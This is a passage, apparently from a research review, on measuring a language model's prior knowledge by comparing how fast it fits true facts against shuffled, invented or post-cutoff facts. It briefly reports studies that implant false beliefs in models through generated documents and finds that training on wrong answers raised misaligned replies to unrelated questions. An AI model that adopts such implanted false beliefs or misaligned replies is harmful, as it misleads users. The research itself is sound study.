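Arpit and colleagues also found that when they replaced the images with noise, the remaining variation in difficulty matched what chance would produce. With real images and random labels it did not, so some images were easier to fit than others even with meaningless labels. Some questions may likewise be easy to fit whatever their answer, which is a reason to keep the questions identical in both runs.

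Researchers use a related control for probes, small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal representations. A probe can score well because the representations contain the property or because the probe itself learned it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, proposes assigning each distinct word a random tag and training the same probe to predict it. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones. Hewitt and Liang found that two layers of the language model ELMo with nearly equal part-of-speech accuracy differed greatly in selectivity. The method is still in use, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

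A word keeps its random tag wherever it appears. Similarly, each fact should keep the same random answer in every question about it. If a training set contains three paraphrases of a question about someone's birthplace, all three should have the same false answer. Otherwise the shuffled examples contradict one another while the true ones reinforce one another, and the model will fit the true ones faster even if it knew nothing about the person beforehand.

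Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compared codelengths instead of accuracies. They used ELMo and about 950,000 tagged English words, training a probe on growing portions of the data, from 0.1% to half, and adding up its losses on each following portion. For the control, they drew the random tags according to how often each real tag occurred.

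| ELMo layer | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Codelength of real tags | Codelength of random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags, but they took 1.7 times as many bits to learn. At layer 1, a gap of under six percentage points in accuracy corresponded to a fivefold difference in codelength. How fast a classifier learns can therefore show a difference that is not visible in its final accuracy. This is encouraging for comparisons of fitting speed, since a model trained for 50 epochs may fit every label, true or shuffled.

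The codelengths don't transfer directly to facts, though. The random tags at layer 1 take only about 0.54 bits per word, compared with 5.5 bits for a blind guess among the 45 tags, because words recur and the probe can memorize each word's tag. When a question appears only once in a training set, there is no earlier answer to reuse, so on the first pass through the data, shuffled facts should have a codelength of at least the entropy of their answers.

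*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too trivial to resemble language. A rule with no learned parameters can solve them by returning the tag each word had in training and the most common tag for any new word. This objection matters less for facts, because recalling an isolated fact such as a birthplace is a lookup in both the real task and the control task.

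A second, more relevant objection is that pretraining helps with random labels too. Control tasks assume that representations contain nothing about these labels, so that any success is due to the probe. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probed model was randomly initialised instead of pretrained. Pretraining presumably helps by giving each word a distinct representation. The speed at which a pretrained model fits shuffled facts is therefore a baseline for that model only.

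### Excess description length under random labels

To estimate how much of a prequential codelength reflects anything the model could use again, EDL subtracts the final model's codelength for the same number of fresh examples. Donoway and colleagues proved that the expected value of EDL is zero when the labels are random. Their proof assumes that each label is drawn uniformly from $k$ answers, independently of the question and of every other label. No predictor can then do better on average than giving every answer a probability of $1/k$. If the model does this throughout training, its codelength is $n \log_2 k$ bits for both the $n$ training examples and $n$ fresh ones, so the difference is zero.

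The result of zero also depends on the model not becoming overconfident. Donoway and colleagues extend the argument to models that memorise the labels, reasoning that memorising cannot improve predictions of fresh labels and that the net effect is about zero. But overconfidence after many epochs can make EDL negative, as with group B earlier. Suppose that 1,000 random labels with 64 possible answers take 6 bits each to encode on the first pass, and that the memorising model ends up with a loss of 9 bits per fresh question. EDL is then −3,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge this possibility elsewhere in the paper. The result of zero is therefore safest for short training runs.

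Pretrained models can also violate the assumption in the other direction. A model that has already learned many of the facts starts with confident predictions that the random labels contradict, and its loss falls as training makes those predictions less confident. Since the fresh labels are random too, the lower confidence also reduces the loss on them, which makes EDL positive. Unequal answer frequencies have the same effect, so shuffled labels don't guarantee an EDL of zero the way uniform draws do.

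Donoway and colleagues report that, in companion experiments, EDL fell to nearly zero when they randomly permuted the labels. This check is useful for skills such as arithmetic, where true labels share a rule and should produce a much larger EDL. It is less useful for isolated facts, because EDL can also be close to zero for true facts that the model doesn't know. With facts, shuffling may be most useful for testing the training set. If EDL is clearly positive on shuffled facts, the model has learned the format or the answer frequencies, or has learned to rely less on its prior knowledge. Any of these could also affect the curves for true facts.

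### Answers that contradict stored facts

A shuffled pair is meant to be an example the model knows nothing about. But when the model knows the true answer, the shuffled answer contradicts it, so training has to overcome the old association as well as create a new one.

Suppose a model assigns 71% probability to the true answer to each question in group A, for a loss of 0.5 bits, and divides the rest equally among the other three answers. The loss on a false label is then 3.36 bits. About a third of the shuffled labels are still correct by chance, so the average loss on shuffled pairs starts at 2.37 bits instead of 1.75. The initial gap between true and shuffled pairs is therefore 1.87 bits, about 1.5 times the 1.25 bits by which the model's knowledge lowers the loss. The loss on shuffled pairs can fall to 1.75 bits as the model learns to stop using its prior knowledge, but the steps this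 takes will make those pairs seem slower to fit.

The exaggeration affects the size of the gap more than its existence, because labels can't contradict associations that a model doesn't have. But those associations need not be facts. The answer "Peru" for someone with a Finnish surname also contradicts a model's associations, even if the person never appeared in its training data.

Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, provide some evidence that such contradictions matter. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, for 40 steps on 5,000 questions about facts from Wikidata. In another run, they replaced each answer with a random one for the same property, so a question about someone's military branch still had a military branch as its answer. Exact-match accuracy on 2,000 other questions was 28.75% after training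 on true answers and 10.75% after training on shuffled ones. When any reply containing the right answer counted as correct, accuracy still fell from 29.85% to 12.45%, so answer format doesn't explain most of the difference.

Unfamiliar answers alone lowered accuracy far less. When Yuan and colleagues trained the model on 2,500 true facts that it had previously got wrong, accuracy was 27.55%. The training set was half the size, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model doesn't treat shuffled facts simply as new ones.

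They examined the contradiction more directly by placing solved examples in the prompt instead of training on them. With ten correct examples, LLaMA-65B answered 52.45% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 42.90% with shuffled answers to questions it had got wrong, and to 26.60% with shuffled answers to questions it had got right. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 showed almost no difference between the two kinds of shuffled examples when given ten, but with 32 it scored 40.55% with the first kind and 29.95% with the second. Shuffled examples in the prompt did not affect LLaMA-7B, even though training on them had harmed it badly. All these figures measure accuracy on other questions, so they show that contradiction has an effect but not how much it slows fitting.

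A model can also keep an old association after it has learned to fit a new label. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sport, at five levels of wrongness. The model then gave similarly wrong answers to new questions, but still gave the true answers more probability when it had to choose between options. In a separate experiment, they trained the model to assert false versions of 12 recent facts. It asserted all 12, yet an internal measure of how strongly it still favoured the true version varied considerably from fact to fact. If the strength of the conflict between old associations and new labels varies in the same way, researchers cannot correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every shuffled example.

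Training a model to contradict what it knew also had side effects. As the answers in the arithmetic set became more wrong, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. A model trained on shuffled facts may therefore differ from its counterpart in more than the facts it learned. Absurd answers probably make this worse, which is another reason to avoid shuffling answers across the whole set.

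### Networks that fit wrong labels first

The control assumes that, without prior knowledge, a model would fit true and shuffled pairs equally fast. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found networks that fit wrong labels sooner than right ones. They trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113) and replaced the right answer with a random wrong one in a chosen share of the training examples. Accuracy rose first on the wrong labels, with four optimisers and in both small and large networks. The difference was modest, and it was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

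Their explanation uses the gradients of the two groups. Let $g_c$ and $g_n$ be the summed gradients of the loss on the clean and noisy examples, and let $N_c$ and $N_n$ be the numbers of examples. Each update uses the whole training set, so it follows the sum of the two gradients. Per unit of learning rate, it lowers the average loss in each group by about

$$s_c = \frac{g_c \cdot (g_c + g_n)}{N_c}, \qquad s_n = \frac{g_n \cdot (g_c + g_n)}{N_n}$$

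Early in training, the two gradients pointed in partly opposite directions, but both $s_c$ and $s_n$ were positive. Because the noisy group was small, the update could still improve the fit on each noisy example more than on each clean one.

These networks began with no knowledge of addition. They fitted the whole training set long before they could answer new questions, so the right answers were probably as arbitrary to them at first as the wrong ones. Someone timing the training would have found the true pairs slower to fit than the random ones, although the networks had no prior knowledge of either. Something similar could happen with a few shuffled facts among many true ones, and a speed difference of zero would then be the wrong baseline.

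Liu and Lu report the same order for a three-layer network on the MNIST digits, but that result has a simpler explanation. Suppose that the network has memorised nothing and reads a digit equally well whether its label is right or wrong. If it reads a share $a$ of the digits correctly, it can match a wrong label only on the other $1-a$, and it will do so about one time in nine, because there are nine wrong digits. This predicts the reported figures almost exactly:

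| | Accuracy on clean labels | Accuracy on noisy labels | Prediction, $(1-a)/9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% noise, epoch 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.79% |
| 5% noise, epoch 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 5.97% |
| 20% noise, epoch 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.79% |
| 20% noise, epoch 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.77% |

After the first epoch, which was a single update, the network classified digits less accurately than chance and therefore matched more of the wrong labels. Accidental matches can't explain the arithmetic result, because with 113 possible answers they would account for less than 1% accuracy, and the large networks went on to fit all the wrong labels.

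Liu and Lu expect the early advantage of wrong labels in the arithmetic result to weaken or disappear when batches are small. Different batches contain different wrong labels, and an update that helps with some of them seldom helps with the rest. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned with batches of 128 and Kaplan and colleagues with batches of 16, so the effect may be small under similar conditions. An easy test is to check whether the model fits true facts it doesn't know at the same speed as shuffled ones.

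Models can also fit wrong labels quickly because the errors follow a pattern. *NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) fine-tuned a pretrained language model to mark the names of people, places and organisations in 5,885 sentences, using labels that contained errors. When the errors came from real sources, such as experts, crowd workers or automatic matching with a database, the model began fitting them immediately. When the researchers generated errors at random with the same rates of confusion between categories, the model learned the correct labels first and the errors much later. A randomly initialised network also fitted the real errors early, so this doesn't require prior knowledge. Many sentences share a human error such as marking "Swiss" as a place, whereas random errors have little in common.

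For facts, shuffled labels are a baseline for arbitrary answers, not for wrong answers in general. A model that learned a popular misconception in pretraining might fit it very quickly, and might also be slow to fit the true answer.

### Speed and the size of the training set

It would be natural to assume that each arbitrary pair takes a fixed number of exposures to memorise. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found that the number falls as the training set grows. They trained convolutional networks on between a sixteenth and all of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, with either true labels or uniform draws from the ten classes. In a third condition, they replaced the photographs with random pixels. The number of epochs needed for 95% accuracy on $n$ training examples was close to

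$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

In the runs with a constant batch size and learning rate, $b$ was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions. The constant $a$ was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels.

With $b$ at 75,000, the formula gives the following numbers of epochs:

| Training examples | True labels | Random labels | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
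| 3,125 | 34.3 | 58.7 | 24.4 | 1.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.8 | 36.2 | 24.4 | 3.1 |

The networks had no prior knowledge in either case, yet the ratio nearly doubled while the difference stayed the same. A claim that a model fits true facts "three times faster" than shuffled ones therefore means little without the size of the training set. Researchers also need to train on equal numbers of true and shuffled examples.

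The term $b/n$ in the formula amounts to a fixed number of updates, however large the training set, because an epoch over $n$ examples takes $n$ divided by the batch size in updates. If the batch size was 128, as in the paper's other experiments, that number is about 590. This looks like a start-up period that every run has to go through, whatever its labels. It would take fewer epochs when each epoch contains more updates, which would help explain why the number of exposures falls. It can't be the whole explanation, because the number of exposures for random labels also fell when Attri and Guth increased the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset, which kept the number of updates per epoch roughly constant. They leave open what the mechanism is and whether the same thing happens when language models learn facts.

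In 2017, Arpit and colleagues found the opposite for images replaced with noise, which took more epochs to fit as the dataset grew. Spare capacity may explain the disagreement, since the figures from Attri and Guth come from a wide network that could memorise everything. Attri and Guth also found that random labels required wider networks as the dataset grew. A pretrained language model has a lot of capacity, but fine-tuning that updates only a small set of added parameters has much less, so a larger dataset could increase or decrease the number of epochs needed.

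### One run or two

Researchers can mix true and shuffled examples in one training run or train a separate copy of the model on each. In a mixed run, both groups go through the same updates, but training on one group can affect how fast the model fits the other. If one adjustment can bring out many stored facts, training on the true pairs will lead the model to make it. That adjustment also raises the probability of the true answers to questions whose labels are now false, which makes those labels harder to fit. The model can't learn to disregard its knowledge either, because that knowledge is correct for the true examples and nothing in a question reveals whether its label is false.

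In a separate shuffled run, the stored facts don help the model fit the labels, except where a shuffled label happens to be correct, so the model can learn to stop relying on them. The conflict between facts and labels should therefore fade sooner than in a mixed run, and the gap in fitting speed should be smaller. However, the two copies of the model become more different as they train, so differences in fitting speed may partly reflect the state of the whole model.

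Separate runs also allow researchers to estimate the conflict by shuffling known and unknown facts separately. The losses below are made up, but they show the calculation for questions with group A's answer frequencies:

| | True answers | Shuffled answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts | 0.50 bits | 2.20 bits | 1.70 bits |
| Unknown facts | 1.40 bits | 1.75 bits | 0.35 bits |

The loss on shuffled answers is 0.45 bits higher for known facts than for unknown ones, which is an estimate of the effect of conflict with what the model already knows. The unknown facts still have a gap of 0.35 bits, which is an estimate of how much the wording helps the model predict the answer. Subtracting both from the original gap of 1.70 bits leaves 0.90 bits, a little over half, for stored facts.

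The estimate for wording is probably too low, because many questions whose wording leads to a correct guess are counted among the known facts.

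## Invented facts about invented entities

A shuffled answer can contradict something the model has already learned, but an invented fact about an invented person contradicts nothing it has learned about that person, because the name was not in its earlier training data. Researchers can therefore use such facts as a fictitious-entity baseline, treating the speed at which the model fits them as its speed without prior knowledge.

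Anyone who makes up a fact after a model's training has ended can be sure that the model never saw it. Gekhman and colleagues, by contrast, had to infer from 170 wrong answers that PaLM 2-S did not know a fact. *MixSD* (2026), which studies ways of adding knowledge to models, uses fictional facts because datasets of real or altered facts may overlap with the pretraining text.

Once invented facts are published, they are no longer guaranteed to be new to a model. *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately put 130 published entries about fictional people and events into the pretraining data for its French-English models, and other developers could include such entries by accident when they collect text from the web. Generating new facts for each experiment is safer.

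### Three ways to invent a fact

| Subject | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | Invented | Where was the Ring of Silence Protocol first tested? Lake Ypsilon |
| Invented | Real | Where was James Frida Zhu born? Shanghai |
| Real | False | Where was Barack Obama born? London |

The first example comes from a dataset that Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues generated with GPT-4o for *FictionalQA* (2025). Both the subject and the answer are new. A model may fit "Lake Ypsilon" more slowly than "Shanghai" just because the string is unfamiliar, so a comparison with real facts would confound the novelty of the fact with the novelty of the answer.

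The second construction avoids this by reusing the birthplaces of the real people in the training set, with the same lengths and frequencies, so only the subject and its link to the answer are new. Zucchet and colleagues built their biographies this way. Each person has a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and no attribute can be worked out from the others. The researchers also tested each person's facts in sentence templates that the model had not seen for that person, so reciting a training sentence would not raise its score.

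A model can fit an invented example without learning much of the fact it states. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, trained small Qwen and Llama models on claims about invented people. In one set of runs, the models gave the right answer to 71–79% of the original prompts but only 39–41% of paraphrased ones.

The third construction keeps a real subject and changes the answer. As with shuffling, the new answer may contradict one the model has already stored.

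### The case against invented facts

Gekhman and colleagues object to invented subjects because most new facts concern subjects that already appear in a model's training data. A model may have been trained on text about Barack Obama without learning where he was born, and an experiment with only invented people would leave out such cases. They also object to false answers about real subjects. If a model has already learned that Obama was born in Honolulu, training it on a different birthplace would update a fact rather than add a new one. They used real facts instead, and estimate that at most 3% of their Unknown examples were misclassified.

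This choice was reasonable for studying what happens when developers fine-tune on typical new facts. The 3% figure is less reassuring for detecting latent knowledge, because it leaves out any knowledge that fine-tuning failed to bring out. Researchers who use invented facts don't need to estimate how much the model already knew.

There is good evidence that revising a fact differs from learning a new one. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) trained models on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 more. When the later facts did not conflict with the models' existing knowledge, the models could often learn them without losing it. Conflicting facts destroyed much of that knowledge in models of every size tested.

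It is less certain that models also fit conflicting facts more slowly. Metales and Grabenheinrich mixed claims about invented people with false answers about real subjects. Their learner, which trained only on claims to which it assigned low probability, accepted 99–100% of the false answers about real subjects and 68–86% of the false claims about invented people.

The two percentages come from different tests. A lie about an invented person had to be more probable than each of the 11 to 17 other possible values, while a false answer about a real subject only had to be more probable than the true one. The choice of test can change the result considerably. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct completion a higher probability than a single sampled error 77.6% of the time, but gave it only 59.0% of the probability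 when the comparison included every error the generator could produce.

Metales and Grabenheinrich also let the model answer freely and applied one rule to both groups. The learner stated 98% of the false answers about real subjects, compared with 71–79% of the true claims about invented people. The exposures still weren't equal, because false answers about known facts always seemed improbable and so always entered training. A learner that picked claims at random accepted 88.9% of them on the two-way test. These figures describe the end of training, not its speed, but they are a reason not to assume that contradiction always makes an example harder. A familiar subject may make the new answer easier to associate with it, which could outweigh the conflict.

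### Plausibility

Invented facts also differ in how likely they seem to the model. The most direct evidence that this affects learning comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues' *Believe It or Not* (2025). They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to believe 24 false claims, one at a time, using generated documents that treated each claim as true. The claims ranged from conceivable news events to an inverse cube law of gravity. For the more plausible ones, the model's answers mostly agreed with the claim after training on 10,000 documents. For the most implausible ones, agreement was still rising at 40,000.

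The untuned model's log-probability for the false claim, measured with multiple-choice questions, predicted how well the training would work, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most tests. The model's ratings of the claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a weaker predictor. Loss before training therefore helps predict how hard an invented fact will be to learn, though it leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained, and the sample was only 24 claims.

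A false statement can also seem likely to a model before fine-tuning. For one group of claims, Slocum and colleagues took surprising events from after the model's training cutoff and wrote versions in which those events had not happened. The untuned model often favoured these false versions because the real events were unlikely.

An older experiment suggests that memory may not rise or fall steadily with plausibility. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, inserted five outlandish paragraphs into the fine-tuning data of Google's PaLM models. Each paragraph also had a mundane version and a jumbled version. All three contained the same four to six keywords, so the words to be remembered were identical. The models remembered the outlandish versions for more than 10,000 further training steps and forgot the other two sooner.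 The experiment measured how long a memory lasts, which need not match how fast it forms, and five paragraphs are too few to establish a general rule.

Whether the answers follow a pattern may matter more than whether they are false, as with the labelling errors in *NOISEBENCH*. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* found that models trained on contradictory data did not filter out a single coherent false rule. Invented facts with a hidden pattern, such as all employees of one company living in Cairo, would similarly be easier to fit than facts drawn independently.

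### Crossing familiar entities with new facts

The objection that most new facts concern familiar subjects has a fairly simple answer. Researchers can keep the invented subjects and add a group of new facts about familiar ones. This gives a two-by-two design, in which the familiarity of the entity and the novelty of the fact vary separately. The numbers below are made-up average epochs to a first correct answer:

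| | Known fact | New fact |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar entity | 2 | 7 |
| Unfamiliar entity | ? | 10 |

An experiment that compared known facts about real people only with invented facts about invented people would find a gap of eight epochs. Knowing the fact saves five of these when the entity is familiar (top row). Familiarity with the entity saves the other three, even though the model has never seen the fact (right-hand column). Someone who used only the fictitious-entity baseline would attribute all eight to prior knowledge of the fact.

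Popularity measures alone can't separate prior knowledge from surface ease. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) measures an entity's popularity by how many links point to it, and notes that this doesn't capture how often a complete fact about the entity occurs. For example, a famous person's birthplace may appear in thousands of documents while their university appears in very few.

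**Known facts about familiar entities** are the easiest cell to fill. These are the HighlyKnown examples from earlier experiments or, in a test for latent knowledge, facts that researchers suspect the model encodes but does not output.

**New facts about familiar entities** need more care, because the invented answer must not contradict one the model has already learned. It is best to invent a birthplace for a real person whose birthplace the model doesn't seem to have learned. Trivia also avoids contradictions, since no model has firmly learned how many yellow cards an obscure referee issued, but trivia questions use different templates from questions about birthplaces, and numerical answers may be harder in themselves. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, found that Gemini 1.5 models learned numerical facts less well than categorical ones.

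Metales and Grabenheinrich offer a way to check for a conflict. They take the untuned model's loss on the claim and subtract its loss on its own preferred answer:

$$g = -\log p_0(\text{claim}) + \log p_0(\text{preferred answer})$$

Both losses are averages per token. Suppose the answers are single tokens and the model gives London 2% and its most probable answer, Manchester, 8%. The gap is $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, so the model doesn't strongly favour either answer. If it gives Honolulu 95% and London 0.1%, the gap is about 6.9. Metales and Grabenheinrich treated a gap of 6 or more as a contradiction. A lie about a known fact had a larger gap than a new fact about an invented person in only 78–83% of random pairings. The gap has to be measured on the untuned model. In a pilot that measured it on the model during training, the rule rejected 46% of the true claims, because the model had become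 overconfident about patterns it had just learned.

**New facts about unfamiliar entities** are the fictitious-entity baseline. Zhao and colleagues came close to comparing this cell with the one above it. They took real entities from short Wikipedia articles, wrote a fictional counterpart for each, and invented facts about both. After fine-tuning, accuracy was similar for real and fictional entities, which is some evidence that familiarity matters little. But they chose short articles to avoid famous subjects, so the models may barely have known the real entities either. Two groups can also reach the same final accuracy even if one took much longer to fit.

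Known facts about unfamiliar entities are hard to find, because a model normally learns a fact by reading about the entity. A model that knows that the comb jelly *Coeloplana huchonae* lives in the Red Sea must have seen the name in its training data at least once. A model can guess some answers from the name alone, such as the location of the University of Turku, without having stored the fact.

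The value of the missing cell affects how to divide the gap. If it were 5 epochs in the example, knowing the fact would save 5 epochs for either kind of entity. If it were 7, knowing the fact would save only 3 epochs for an unfamiliar entity, and the two advantages would partly depend on each other. This is a minor problem for most tests of latent knowledge, because they use facts about familiar entities, and the top row gives the relevant comparison.

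Researchers could approximate the missing cell by continuing a model's pretraining on text about invented people. The text would state the birthplace and nine other facts for one group, only the nine other facts for a second, and only the birthplace for a third. A fourth group would not appear in the text. The people with only a birthplace would still be slightly familiar, but much less so than those with ten facts.

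Existing experiments have only compared people whose names and facts were both familiar to the model with people whose names and facts were both new. Dang and colleagues made whole biographies known before fine-tuning, so the faster fit on those people could come partly from familiar names. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning a small model on new people quickly damaged its knowledge of people from pretraining, before it had learned much about the new ones. Fine-tuning on some of the original people didn't cause this damage, but their names and facts were both familiar, so this comparison can't separate the effect of familiar names from that of familiar facts either.

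### Names

Invented names can make a baseline too slow to fit. Language models break rare words into several tokens, so a made-up name may become a long sequence of tokens that the model has seldom seen together. Zucchet and colleagues describe how models combine the tokens of a name in the first attention layer, then use the result to look up what they have stored about the person. A model may therefore need extra training to distinguish an unfamiliar name from similar ones before it can attach a fact to it. The comparison would then overstate how much prior knowledge helps the model fit real facts.

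Names made of common parts, such as James Frida Zhu, avoid most of the fragmentation, but the parts can be cues to the answer, as "Zhu" is to Shanghai. Researchers can deal with both problems by recombining the first names and surnames of the real people in the training set and assigning the answers at random. The surnames then don't help predict the invented people's answers, but they may help predict the real people's, so the wording can still account for part of the difference in how fast the model fits the two sets.

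### Guessable answers

Models can also fit a baseline of invented facts too fast. When a language model writes the facts, it tends to draw on stereotypes, so another model trained on similar text may be able to predict the facts.

FictionalQA shows how hard this is to prevent. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 100 events, write documents about them in five styles, such as news articles and blog posts, and produce questions with short answers. They then trained Llama and Gemma models on batches that were 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. As a first check, they gave the models the beginning of a document and asked for its last 50 tokens. Before training, the models almost never reproduced these tokens exactly, and the same was true after training for documents they had not trained on.

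The models memorised the training documents quickly, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues attribute this to the documents' realistic style. They contrast such documents with random strings of tokens or bytes, which should be improbable under a model. Random strings would be just as certain to be new, but they would be a poor baseline for facts in ordinary prose because the model would also have to learn an unnatural sequence.

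Near-zero completion proves less about the answers. A model can fail to reproduce 50 tokens exactly and still guess a name or a place. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested for this by asking GPT-4o each question with and without the document, and their multiple-choice tests used only questions that it couldn't answer without it. Even so, Llama 3.1 8B did better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and training helped it almost as much with events it had never read about:

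| | Questions | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 1,984 | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Events left out of training | 1,052 | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The half-point difference between the gains could easily be due to chance. Without the second row, the first would look like clear evidence that the model had learned facts about the events. It seems to have mostly learned what answers in this dataset look like. For example, one question about an event left out of training asked who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon, and Thomas Bright was the only option that was a person. The phrase "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions. Among the questions about left-out events that the model went from getting wrong to getting right, it had at first chosen that phrase in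 30%.

These models were trained on documents, not on the questions, so the experiment measures transfer rather than how fast a model fits its training examples. But a model trained directly on invented questions could learn the same patterns in the generator's output, which would make it fit later examples faster.

### Checks before training and on held-out facts

Drawing answers at random from a list keeps stereotypes from shaping the invented facts. Metales and Grabenheinrich gave each invented person a birthplace, profession, language, instrument and sport from lists of 12 to 18 values. Before training, their model ranked the right value first for 6% of the facts, about the rate expected by chance.

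Accuracy can miss a weak tendency to favour the right answer, so it helps to check the loss as well. The raw loss is hard to interpret because an untuned model also gives probability to answers outside the list. Suppose there are 16 equally common answers and the model divides 10% of its probability evenly among them. Its loss is $\log_2(16/0.1)$, or 7.3 bits. Rescaling the 16 probabilities to add up to 1 gives a loss of 4 bits, the value for a model that knows nothing about the people. An average rescaled loss clearly below 4 bits would mean the answers are partly guessable.

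If a language model has to write the facts, it can write them in pairs. Zhao and colleagues generated mutually exclusive alternatives, such as 317 or 305 yellow cards for the same fictional referee. Choosing the training fact from each pair at random would prevent the model being trained from guessing which alternative was chosen, though it could still learn the generator's usual phrasing.

To measure that kind of learning, researchers need to leave some invented facts out of training and follow the model's loss on them too. If the loss falls from 4 bits to 1 on the training facts and from 4 to 3.2 on the others, then about 0.8 bits of the improvement came from general patterns. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a stricter rule for a single string $s$ in a training set $D$. The model begins to memorise the string at the first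 epoch $e$ when

$$\text{loss}_e(D, s) < \min_{e'} \text{loss}_{e'}(D \setminus \{s\}, s)$$

The right-hand side is the lowest loss the string reaches at any point in a training run that excludes it. Using the minimum matters because the loss on held-out facts often falls at first and then rises as the model becomes overconfident. Comparing the two losses at the same late epoch would count this rise as memorisation. Training a separate copy of the model for every fact would take a lot of compute, but invented facts from the same random generator are interchangeable enough that one held-out group can provide an approximate threshold for all of them.

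## Real facts from after the training cutoff

News events supply new facts about familiar entities, so researchers don't have to invent them. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), a test of commercial fine-tuning services, includes a question about the temperature at Dodger Stadium before a baseball game on September 8, 2024 (103 degrees Fahrenheit). Training data that end in 2023 can't include this temperature, though they probably include a lot about the stadium.

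Facts from after the training cutoff are true, and people have written about them in ordinary prose. They could serve as the new facts about familiar entities in the two-by-two design. A researcher would train a model on facts from before and after its cutoff and treat a faster fit on the older ones as a sign of prior knowledge. That inference can be wrong if the model has already seen some of the new facts, if it can guess them, or if the old questions are easier for some other reason.

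### Approximate cutoffs

Developers publish a cutoff date to tell users when answers may be out of date, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn against treating it as a guarantee that the model has seen nothing newer. The date may apply only to pretraining, and the user preference data that developers add later can contain newer facts. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no knowledge of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When a system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to November 15. The correct answer may not be evidence of a leak, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

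A model's knowledge can also end well before its stated training cutoff. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested models on monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles to find the month whose text the models predicted best. For the RedPajama models, that month was in 2019, although their training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. The web pages in their training data contained many older copies of the same articles.

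Some models' knowledge of events drops at more than one date. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and searched for sudden drops in the scores. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. It is therefore less likely to know a fact from mid-2024 than one from 2022, even though both precede its declared cutoff of January 2025.

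These errors tend to hide prior knowledge. Suppose known facts take 3 epochs to fit on average and unknown ones take 11, so the true gap is 8. If the model doesn't know a share $a$ of the old facts, and a share $b$ of the new facts leaked into its training, the measured gap is

$$(1 - a - b) \times 8$$

With $a$ at 30% and $b$ at 10%, it shrinks to 4.8 epochs.

Refusals may slow fitting for a reason unrelated to the facts. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions about events after December 2024. A model with this habit has to unlearn it before it can give the labelled answers to new questions. Pretrained models without instruction tuning should have less of this problem.

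The safest new facts come from after the model's release, because the model can't have trained on them if its weights haven't changed since. Paleka and colleagues also suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff. Old facts should come from well before the cutoff, but this widens the time gap between the two sets and makes them harder to compare.

### Guessable facts

A model can predict some facts it has never seen, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. Pęzik and colleagues rejected a question about that date when selecting from 8,415 candidate questions from the news. They kept only a fifth of the candidates, after checking by hand that each answer was specific to its time and hard to predict.

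Re-elected incumbents and perennial champions are less obvious cases. Suppose 31 players could win a tournament, and last year's winner wins again 70% of the time. A model that knows only the list of players needs $\log_2 31$, or 4.95 bits, to encode this year's winner. A model that also knows who won last year needs, on average,

$$0.7 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.7} + 0.3 \log_2 \frac{30}{0.3} = 2.35 \text{ bits}$$

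The model saves 2.6 bits on a fact that is missing from its training data. This doesn't harm the comparison if the facts from before the cutoff are equally guessable, but there is little reason to expect two separately collected sets to match in this way.

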